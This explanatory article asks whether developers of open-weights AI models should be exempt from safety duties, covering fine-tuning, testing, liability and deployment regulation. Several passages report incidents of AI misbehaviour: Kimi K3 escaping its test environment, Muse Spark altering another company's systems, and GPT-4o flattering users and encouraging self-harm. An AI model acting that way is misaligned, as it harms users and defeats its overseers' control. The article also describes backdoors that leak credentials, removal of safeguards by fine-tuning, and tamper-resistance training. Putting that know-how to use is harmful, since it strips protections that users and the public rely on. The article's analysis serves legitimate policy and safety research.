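# Should developers of open-weights AI models be exempt from safety requirements?

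## What is an open-weights model, and what do safety requirements ask of its developer?

An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers and governments disagree about whether publishers of these models should have to meet the safety requirements that apply to models kept on a company's own servers. On 4 August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that it would leave open-weights models out of its voluntary safety tests, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, which cites two unnamed sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, mentions proposals both for special exemptions, such as from reporting duties, and for special requirements, such as stricter testing before release.

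### What the weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines those numbers with stored numbers, called weights or parameters, by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

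Ergo, an open-weights model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and runs through an enormous quantity of text. At each step the developer's computers measure how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually followed (call this error $L$) and shift every weight $w$ slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

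$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the weights are the product of that spending. Anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without repeating the work.

Because weights can't be run on their own, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weights model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces), a full description of its architecture, and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input.

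### What a downloader can do, and what a customer of a closed model cannot

Someone who has all this can run the model on their own machine, with no account or internet connection. They can also examine its internal workings, change it, and pass copies on. The original developer sees none of this. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weights models through a hosting company, which doesn't have to be the developer. For example, Amazon sells access to models from the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI through its cloud service Bedrock.

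The most important kind of change is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. It uses the update rule above, but starts from the finished weights and uses far fewer examples, say a few thousand medical notes, or texts in a language that the original developer neglected. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers have to be trained. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and trains two thin grids, $B$ (4,096 by 8) and $A$ (8 by 4,096), so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. Together, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as $W$.

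Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled developer with a single server can fine-tune a model using LoRA. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese laboratory that releases open weights and so has a commercial stake in how governments treat them.) The result is a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying another developer's release. Its maker can upload it, and a person with no technical skill can then download it and run it without further changes. Other groups can also fine-tune a derivative model again, sometimes producing a long chain of derivatives.

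A closed model reaches its users only through a service. Customers send text through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back. The provider may filter both the request and the answer, among other steps the customer cannot see. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the altered weights on their own machines. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, closed models differ from open ones in that the original developer prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to their basic functions. The developer can also fix a fault for every user with a single repair.

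A developer can offer a model through an API and also publish its weights, as the French company Mistral does with its trillion-parameter Large 4. Mistral warns that its API's protections do not automatically carry over to copies that customers run themselves, so those customers have to build their own (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026).

Publishing weights also cannot be undone, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. Sites where developers share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a model from their own pages, which makes it harder for a casual user to find, but copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere remain.

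### Open weights, open source and fully open releases

Most of these models are not "open source" in the sense the term has for software, though journalists and companies often call them all that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that everyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

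That last item does not include the data themselves, and people in the field still disagree about whether it should. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source AI" for releases that include the actual training data, such as the OLMo models from the non-profit institute Ai2. The table below is a shortened version of the grading in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with OLMo as the example in the last row.

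| What the developer makes available | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an app or API | Send requests and receive answers | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| The same, plus a fine-tuning service | Adjust a version that stays with the provider | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights, and code to run them | Download, run, modify and copy the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, training data and code, with limits on use | Also study and retrace the training | BLOOM (BigScience) |
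| Weights, training data and code, without limits on use | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

The first two rows are closed models. The models in the last three rows have downloadable weights, so a fully open model is an open-weights model released with additional components. The boundaries between grades are slightly unclear. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts OpenAI's gpt-oss models as open-weight, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* classifies them as "partially open".

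Meta licenses Llama under restrictive conditions, and Amazon lets people modify Ergo and build it into commercial products if they follow its acceptable use policy. These terms are legal promises, and nothing in the model file enforces them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Chinese users had used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence expressly forbade. It concludes that whether people can get the weights matters more for governance than what the licence says.

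### Eight kinds of duty

Safety requirements for developers come from statutes, voluntary codes and pledges that companies sign. They include eight kinds of duties, the first four of which apply mainly before release and the other four mainly after it.

1. Pre-release testing. The developer evaluates the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before others receive it. For example, security specialists might spend some weeks finding out whether the model can break into a practice network. Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights, according to Tse and colleagues.

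2. Documentation. The developer writes down how it built and tested the model and where the model does badly. A hospital that wants to build on the model could then read that it often gets drug doses wrong.

3. Safeguards. The developer takes measures that make harm less likely, either inside the weights or around them. It might train the model to decline requests for malicious software, and add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of harmful requests on average across three public tests; this is the company's own figure.

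4. Protection of the weights from theft. A developer might let only a handful of employees copy the file, and log every attempt. The possible thieves range from amateur hackers to states, though by December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a case of stolen weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For an open-weights developer this duty can only concern the time before release.

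5. Monitoring of use. Whoever runs the service watches for abuse. If one account asks for ransomware in a hundred different wordings, the provider notices and closes it.

6. Incident reporting. The developer tells an authority when its model has contributed to serious harm, such as a break-in at a power company. Firms that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit themselves to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI, which all release open weights, are among the signatories.

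7. Withdrawal or shutdown. The developer takes a dangerous model out of use, or an authority orders it to. A company might switch off its service overnight after users discover that it gives working instructions for a poison. In the United States a business leaders' group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.

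8. Liability for harm. A court can make the developer pay for damage. Criminals use a model to lock a hospital's records, say, and the hospital sues the developer for having skipped the tests that would have revealed the danger. The Leadership Now Project asks for liability rules as well. If a third party modified the model before the harm occurred, it is unclear who should answer for it.

Many of the same proposals include outside audits, which can be seen as a check on the other duties. An auditor looks at whether the developer ran its tests, or whether its internal controls work. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House, have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

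A full exemption would free open-weights developers from all eight duties that apply to other developers, while a partial one would free them from only some, such as monitoring and withdrawal.

### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Chinese laboratories are the most prominent developers of open-weights models. DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.AI (GLM) all publish models that businesses can adapt and run themselves. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default. The institute is an American think tank that wants US firms to publish more weights of their own. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, investors began to doubt how long the American lead in AI would last, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources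 say*.

Several of the richest companies in the world also release open-weights models. Meta has released the Llama series. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run AI models, publishes a family called Nemotron. OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, but in August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weights models since GPT-2 in 2019. Amazon gives away Ergo's weights and also charges for running it on Bedrock. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it had kept out of training, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, and 85.3 for the current Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral is younger and smaller than these firms, but in September 2026 it raised 3.3 billion dollars at a valuation of 24 billion.

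Non-profit and academic groups work on a different scale. Ai2 publishes OLMo and Tülu 3 with the full training pipeline, a university team at MIT released Boltz-1, and the research collaboration BigScience made BLOOM. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of notable open models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. It recorded about 410,000 downloads for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and about 1,200 for IFM's K2-Horizon, though both came out on 4 September.

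Notable models are a small share of the total. Hugging Face says it hosts over three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Even the most popular models vary widely in size and purpose. Among the ten text-generation models that users downloaded most from the site in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times larger than others. One team seemed to want a cheap and efficient small model, while another company was openly working towards artificial general intelligence.

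"Open-weights developer" is therefore a loose category, and a company can belong to it for one release but not the next. Some model families contain both downloadable and closed releases. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists mention in their papers, classified these families release by release where possible, and did not automatically count a mention of the family name alone as open-weight. The category also includes people who have never trained a model from scratch, such as a graduate student who fine-tunes a Qwen model and uploads the result.

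## What is the argument for exempting open-weights developers?

The White House told AI companies that it would leave open-weights models out of its safety tests. Two days later, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, defended the decision in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). His article is the fullest recent case for an exemption, and most of it is about control. A closed developer controls a specific model, its safeguards, the machines it runs on and when customers get access, so a government reviewer has something definite to examine. Once a developer publishes weights, other people fine-tune the model, compress it, connect it to tools and produce thousands of variants. Oktenli doubts that reviewers can learn much about these variants by testing the original.

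Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote an early paper on fine-tuning language models, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the law should regulate how people use AI models, not how they are developed. He made the claim more specific in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a critique of the Californian bill SB 1047, where he proposed that legislators regulate the deployment of AI systems and not the release of models.

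Both men also cite competition and the defensive uses of open models, and Oktenli adds the rivalry with China. These reasons don't depend on whether open models are hard to make safe, so the argument below leaves them out.

### The argument step by step

Put together, and in as strong a form as the material allows, the argument runs like this:

1. A government should impose a safety duty on a developer only if the developer can perform it, and only if performing it would reduce harm by enough to justify the cost.
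2. After publication, the developer does not control who has the weights, how they change them or what they do with them.
3. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into them, or train in new behaviour.
4. So the developer cannot perform duties that depend on continuing control, such as monitoring. The duties it can perform, such as testing, concern a model that the most dangerous users won't run.
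5. A test can even add to the harm, if people take approval of the original for approval of a modified copy.
6. Weights harm nobody until someone runs them as part of a system, and governments can regulate the people who do that.
7. Therefore governments should regulate deployment, and should exempt developers from safety duties for models whose weights they publish.

The argument for exemption needs a principle that connects the difficulty of making open models safe to what the law should require of their developers. People often leave that principle out and say only that "open models are harder to make safe, so their developers should be exempt". With a different principle, the same difficulty supports the opposite conclusion. Özcan and colleagues also start from the fact that nobody can contain a released model, but they use it to argue for tiered release, in which access widens in stages.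 Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise accepts that developers lose control on publication, and looks for chokepoints where government controls could still work.

The first step in the list above is the connecting principle, and it is reasonable because hardly anyone wants a duty that nobody can perform or that does no good. Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth and fifth steps, where people tend to treat three complaints as one: that the duties are impossible, that they are futile, and that they give false assurance. The complaints apply to different duties, and none applies to all eight.

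*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues instead that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones. If that is right, it is a good reason not to place special restrictions on open models, but it does little to justify an exemption, since a government that sees no difference in danger would presumably apply the same rules to both.

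### Impossibility

The principle behind this complaint is "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Philosophers often trace it to Kant. According to Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, people who invoke it today usually reason from someone's lack of an ability to the absence of a duty. Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, finds the principle plausible in some form but easy to misconstrue. Writing $O(d)$ for "the developer ought to do $d$" and $\Diamond d$ for "the developer can do $d$", it says

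$$O(d) \rightarrow \Diamond d, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \neg \Diamond d \rightarrow \neg O(d).$$

The $d$ stands for a single duty, so the argument has to be made separately for each one. Z.AI cannot retrieve GLM-5.3 from the machines behind some 410,000 downloads, so it has no duty to retrieve it. That doesn't settle whether Z.AI should have tested the model in the weeks before release, when it still held every copy, and in fact it had security partners do so. "Ought implies can" would justify a full exemption only if a developer could perform none of the eight duties, including those due before publication. At most the principle supports a partial exemption, from duties such as recalling copies or monitoring what strangers do with them on their own computers. The usual example of such a duty is SB 1047's clause requiring the capability to shut a model down.

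Howard goes further and argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help to cause harm. He concludes that a law requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would prevent them from releasing it at all. This is correct if "safe" means "impossible to misuse", but no closed model would meet that standard either. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, had described a narrower requirement in the open letter that Howard discusses. Developers of very powerful models would test for a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found one. Developers can run such tests, but Howard answers that they can install safeguards only in a system, not in a bare model. That is an empirical claim about how well training can build safeguards into weights, and it doesn't follow from the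 meaning of "general-purpose".

Even if he is right about the safeguards, the developer can still comply by keeping the weights private, though that may be a serious loss for the developer and for everyone who would have used the model.

Legal philosophers have had a similar argument about strict liability, which makes people pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. Lon Fuller thought strict liability demands the impossible, which he counted among the ways a legal system can fail. Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, thinks Fuller was mistaken. In his view, someone whose dynamite kills a passer-by could have acted differently, for example by buying less dynamite, but she had no way to make sure, at the crucial moment, that her actions would not lead to liability.

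That describes the publisher of weights rather well, and it is the part of the impossibility complaint that remains valid. Howard gives the example of Dolphin, which other developers made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B, using about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. Dolphin gave quite different answers from Qwen about Taiwan's status and the detention camps in Xinjiang. Wiener had announced that an original developer would escape liability only if the fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the original computation. On Howard's reading, Alibaba would have been liable for Dolphin, which it didn't make and could have prevented only by not publishing Qwen.

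Gardner's account suggests that whether this is unfair depends on the kind of penalty. If the law spares someone a fine or a prison sentence, nobody else in particular has to bear it. In a private lawsuit, the loss has already happened and somebody has to bear it. If criminals use a derivative model to lock a hospital's records and the original developer owes nothing, the hospital may have to cover the loss itself. So a developer's lack of control is a stronger objection to punishing it than to making it pay compensation. Even for compensation, a rule could reasonably take into account whether the developer had tested the model properly.

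### Futility

The second complaint is that, in Oktenli's words, a federal test of the original release "could become obsolete within days". He gives no example of a test that became obsolete that quickly, but volunteers have published hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. If a government had tested only whether the original refuses dangerous requests, the result would not apply to those versions.

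A tester can measure something else, however. Let $w$ be the published weights, $M_b$ the set of changes that someone with budget $b$ could make to them, and $R$ the harm that a given model could help someone cause. A test of the untouched model estimates $R(w)$. A regulator who worries about modified copies needs

$$R_{\text{worst}}(b) = \max_{m \in M_b} R\big(m(w)\big),$$

the harm from the most dangerous version that a person with that budget could make. Leaving the weights alone is one of the options in $M_b$, so this figure is never lower than $R(w)$.

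Testers can estimate the risk from modifications by making, before release, the changes an attacker would make afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute says that testers who only send inputs and read outputs can't assess this risk, while auditors with full access to a model can estimate worst-case harm more rigorously. Transformer reports that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and decided to publish it after concluding that it did not pose "substantially" greater danger. But OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Transformer adds that developers have no shared standards for these decisions, which seems to be an argument for a safety requirement more than for an exemption.

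Testers try a limited number of modifications, so their estimate is only a lower bound on $R_{\text{worst}}$. Someone may later find a better fine-tuning dataset, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist at the time of the test. But the base model changes little, and Howard notes that developers generally spend more than 99 per cent of a model's training computation on it, before any fine-tuning. Someone who modifies the model over a weekend on a rented server is mostly redirecting abilities it already has. A test of those abilities with the refusals removed should therefore stay informative much longer than a test of the refusals.

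A test meant to certify every copy in circulation forever will fail, but one meant to inform the decision whether to publish only has to be good on the day of that decision. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal and describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He considers this irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, though as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weights model had become that dangerous.

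Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said something that sounds like Oktenli's argument at a conference in Las Vegas. The Straits Times reports that he said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process. He was talking about AI regulation in general and how fast the field moves. His objection, if valid, applies equally to testing closed models, so it can't justify treating open ones differently.

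### Are removable safeguards worth requiring?

Requiring testing is easier to defend against the charge of futility than requiring safeguards, because sceptics can say that attackers will simply delete the safeguards. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that people can sometimes strip a model's safeguards in minutes. He retells how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. But he argues that the possibility of removing a safeguard is not a good reason to leave it out.

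MacCarthy's reply is a little quick on its own, because the fact that safeguards can be removed would be a good reason for an exemption if everybody removed them at once. But he also points out that the ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks. Most people who download a model aren't trying to make a weapon. A company that runs one as a customer-service assistant doesn't want to remove its safeguards, and benefits if the model declines to help a suicidal customer hurt himself. Safeguards can also help prevent accidents, which involve no attacker. MacCarthy mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's site. Training that makes a model less likely to do this protects every user who leaves that training in place.

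So how much value a safeguard loses by being removable depends on the harm. A model's refusals may do almost nothing to stop a determined group with technical help, which can remove them in minutes, but they may prevent accidents and casual misuse nearly as well as in a closed model. Requiring safeguards therefore still makes sense for accidents and casual misuse. For determined groups, the developer can't rely on the safeguards, and the government has to ask how dangerous the model is without them.

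MacCarthy also claims that closed models share the weakness, because people can get round their safeguards through distillation or remove them through fine-tuning. He is partly right, but he makes open and closed models sound more alike than they are. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them. The second model may lack the safeguards, but the first keeps its own, and collecting the answers takes many requests, which the provider can notice and block by closing the account. When someone fine-tunes a closed model, the provider still holds the altered weights, so it can inspect the training data, filter the altered model's output and shut the service down. The publisher of an open model can do none of this to copies that other people run. In a joint paper on managing open-weights models, Microsoft and Nvidia state that safeguards run by a provider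 "are no longer universally enforceable" once organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Both companies profit from the spread of open models, Nvidia through chips and Microsoft through cloud hosting, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difference.

MacCarthy's case doesn't depend on the claim. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test because the testing firm had misconfigured something, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the tests because of that plan. The futility argument is hard to use against him, because the tests look for things the model might do by accident even when no one has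 modified its weights.

### False assurance

The third complaint is that a test can mislead users. Oktenli warns that people who have heard that the government tested a model may trust a downloaded variant that no official has seen, because of a "misleading government-approved glow."

Researchers have planted backdoors, which are concealed responses to a trigger, in existing AI models. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery added one to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When someone ran the altered model inside a coding tool and it met the trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials. In another experiment, described by Help Net Security, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In both cases, a safety test of the original model would not protect someone using the altered version.

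But a well-known technique addresses this complaint about what a label on a file means. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. A tester can publish the hash of the exact file it examined, the developer can sign it, and a downloader's software can check that the downloaded file has the same hash before running it. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend this sort of check before any test of behaviour. Oktenli himself wants open-weights developers to provide hashes. Approval would then apply to one exact file, and downloaders could see that a derivative lacked it.

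Hashes only help people who check them, and they leave honest derivatives, such as a hospital's own fine-tuned version, without approval until somebody tests those too. A matching hash shows that a file is the one that was tested, but the test may have missed something. Still, these are reasons for careful labelling. The public may also be less likely to misread the government's findings than Oktenli supposes, because the American framework may remain private, according to The Straits Times. If the government tells only the developer what it found, the public will have no findings to misread.

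Oktenli's recommendations fall short of a full exemption. Besides hashes, he wants the government to encourage open-weights developers to provide reproducible capability evaluations, disclosures about training and fine-tuning, and a clear account of the conditions behind their safety claims. All of this would be voluntary. But if variants make a federal evaluation obsolete within days, they also make a developer's voluntary evaluation obsolete. If the voluntary evaluation is still worth having, then evaluating the original model is informative, and the remaining disagreement is about whether evaluations should be mandatory and how much they cost.

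### Should the law govern deployment instead of release?

The case for an exemption relies most on the claim that governments would do better to regulate the deployment of models than their release. Howard defines release as making weights and code available to others, and deployment as creating and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. He prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B to show that a list of numbers can't do anything by itself. He argues that a model can cause harm only if someone connects it to inputs and lets its outputs affect something. He concludes that legislators should regulate systems, which testers can examine in their actual setting, with human oversight and filters in place. Oktenli agrees, distinguishing the possibilities of a model in a repository from the authority of an agent with credentials and a live network connection.

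Taken literally, Howard's rule applies to acts and doesn't exempt a class of developers. Mistral would have duties for the service it runs but not for the weights it publishes. OpenAI would have duties even for a model it deploys only internally, because Howard counts internal deployment too. The rule does cover much of what goes wrong. For example, it would apply to a bank that lets a downloaded model approve loans, and regulators could easily find and inspect that bank.

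Regulating how AI is used does much less to stop a criminal working on a private machine. Howard acknowledges that regulation can't control what people do and can only define what is legal, and he points out that theft, fraud and the manufacture of illicit drugs are already crimes. Punishment after the fact may be enough for fraud, since courts can also order repayment, but no penalty makes up for the harm done by a released pathogen. In 2023 Howard proposed that governments protect the sensitive facilities an attacker would need, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA, which he considers a big job but a much smaller one than policing every computer. The proposal is serious, but it depends on somebody finishing that job before a sufficiently dangerous model comes out, and a government can't tell whether a model is that dangerous unless somebody tests it.

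Buytaert makes nearly the same observation but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees that products turn a model's abilities into real authority, and that whoever sets an agent's permissions should answer for them. But the model's developer also controlled its training, testing and release. Buytaert would therefore make each party responsible for what it controls: developers for testing and release decisions, the sites that distribute models for file integrity, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The Manhattan Institute supports open weights but also wants models to pass independent risk evaluations before release. Neither treats a developer's loss of control after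 release as a reason to exempt it from duties before release.

### How far the comparison with other hazardous products goes

Outside AI, the law rarely exempts people who create a danger because the danger is hard to eliminate. Courts usually apply strict liability to using dynamite, to other "ultrahazardous" activities, and to keeping wild animals, as CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability* explains. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) thinks it makes sense for courts to look for danger before imposing strict liability, because such liability has general advantages in controlling risk. Under this pattern, people bear more responsibility for a product that can't be made fully safe even with care.

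The pattern fits open weights imperfectly. Strict liability for dynamite falls first on whoever sets it off, and the developer of an open model is more like the factory, which favours Howard's argument. Buytaert's comparison with cars is closer, since manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards and drivers separately need a licence. But nobody can recall published weights as a car maker can recall a faulty model. Weights can also be copied any number of times, whereas a stick of dynamite explodes only once.

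Some of these differences favour an exemption and others count against it. The developer can't direct how people use the model, so it is harder to justify holding the developer responsible for everything they do with it. But the developer also can't recall the model, so checks before release matter more than they do for a car, which its maker can recall.

MacCarthy prefers to compare models with guns. Governments have banned guns despite the objection that a ban would disarm only the law-abiding, and he thinks public safety has benefited. He argues that an American ban on a model that had failed its tests could likewise be enforced against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would keep the weights from most ordinary users. He admits that it would be hard to enforce against facilities abroad, and would look to cooperation with China for that. The comparison is weakest for catastrophic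 misuse, because a smuggler has to carry each gun across the border, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone determined to have it. Copyright infringement, which he also mentions, is a better parallel, because enforcement makes copies harder to find but doesn't stop them from circulating.

In the United States, model weights also differ from dynamite in that they might count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and advises that any licensing regime for weights include free-speech protections regardless. Those protections would limit how the government could stop a publication, but they would not show that the developer had nothing to test beforehand.

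## How much harder is it to make an open-weights model safe?

Most people on both sides of the dispute accept that open-weights models are harder to make safe than closed ones, but they rarely say how much harder. The difference depends heavily on the safeguard. A filter on a company's server has no effect on a copy running on someone else's computer, but releasing a model's weights does not by itself add knowledge of a dangerous subject the model never learned.

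### Three differences

Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can change them, the developer cannot see what users do with them, and nobody can undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives these as the reasons the risks of open models are hard to manage. Its 22 authors include staff of Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute.

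Some people already change models' weights to do harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weights image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, though this is weaker evidence of harm because a person may dislike refusals for innocent reasons.

The second difference is that the developer can't see how people use the model. A closed provider can ask customers who they are, look for suspicious patterns and learn what people want the model for. Nobody has that overview of an open model, so misuse is harder to police, and researchers struggle to weigh the model's harms against its benefits or to find the best place to intervene.

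Casper and colleagues give an example of why irreversibility matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper came out. Irreversibility is probably the most serious of the three differences. If developers could recall their weights, being unable to see how people used them for a while would matter less, because developers could still act on the first report of serious harm.

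Openness also helps safety research. When DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the inner workings of a model close to the frontier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, think that having more researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody finds a harmful flaw. They add that attackers may use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

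In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weights models, arguing among other things that such models make safeguards easier to develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models and would profit if customers distrusted open ones, although Amodei opposes banning open models and wants the same mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Both sides may be partly right, because open weights make safeguards easier to study but harder to keep in place.

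### What disappears at release

Suppose someone asks a closed model for help with a dangerous pathogen. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If it doesn't, the model may refuse, and if the model answers, another filter may block the answer.

With a downloaded copy only the refusal is left, and the user can keep trying to get past it without anyone noticing. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If the two filters and the refusal each missed one harmful request in ten, and did so independently, all three together would miss

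$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand, while the refusal alone would miss one in ten. Real safeguards tend to miss the same requests, so the true difference is smaller, but a closed provider can afford a mediocre safeguard in a way that the publisher of an open model can't.

| Protection | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them on every exchange | The user can leave them out |
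| Identity checks, monitoring, account bans | The provider can turn a customer away | There is no account to close |
| Later fixes | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the service off | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Remain, though some wordings get past them | Remain until somebody trains them away |
| Knowledge the model never acquired | Absent | Absent until somebody supplies it |

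The first four rows describe measures outside the weights, and the last two describe properties of the weights. The outside measures are still useful to some users of open models. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate filter models (Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard) that a company can run alongside an open model, and a hosting company can filter requests and ban customers. But a user with bad intentions can use the model somewhere that doesn't have these measures.

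Further training can easily remove a model's trained refusals. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. Researchers therefore measure how much effort an attacker needs to undo a safeguard, usually by counting training steps. This measure is crude because steps can use different amounts of text, and an attacker may find computing time easier to get than suitable text.

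### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build safeguards that would survive further training. The basic idea of such methods is to attack the model over and over while training it. The developer's software makes a temporary copy, modifies it as an attacker might, measures how harmful the copy has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, the developer looks for the weights $w$ that solve

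$$\min_w \Big( L(w) + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{average}_{m \in A} R\big(m(w)\big) \Big).$$

Here $L(w)$ is the model's error on ordinary text, $A$ is the set of simulated attacks, $R(m(w))$ is the harm someone could do with the model after attack $m$, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer gives to harm relative to ordinary performance. The method is weak because a real attacker can choose a modification outside $A$. Casper and colleagues observe that each method of this type has trained against only a narrow class of attacks.

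Tamirisa and colleagues applied their method to knowledge useful for weapons and to refusals, and reported that it was the first to hold up under the attacks they tried. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later teams found the method did not withstand fine-tuning well and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison for these reasons and because it was expensive and delicate to run.

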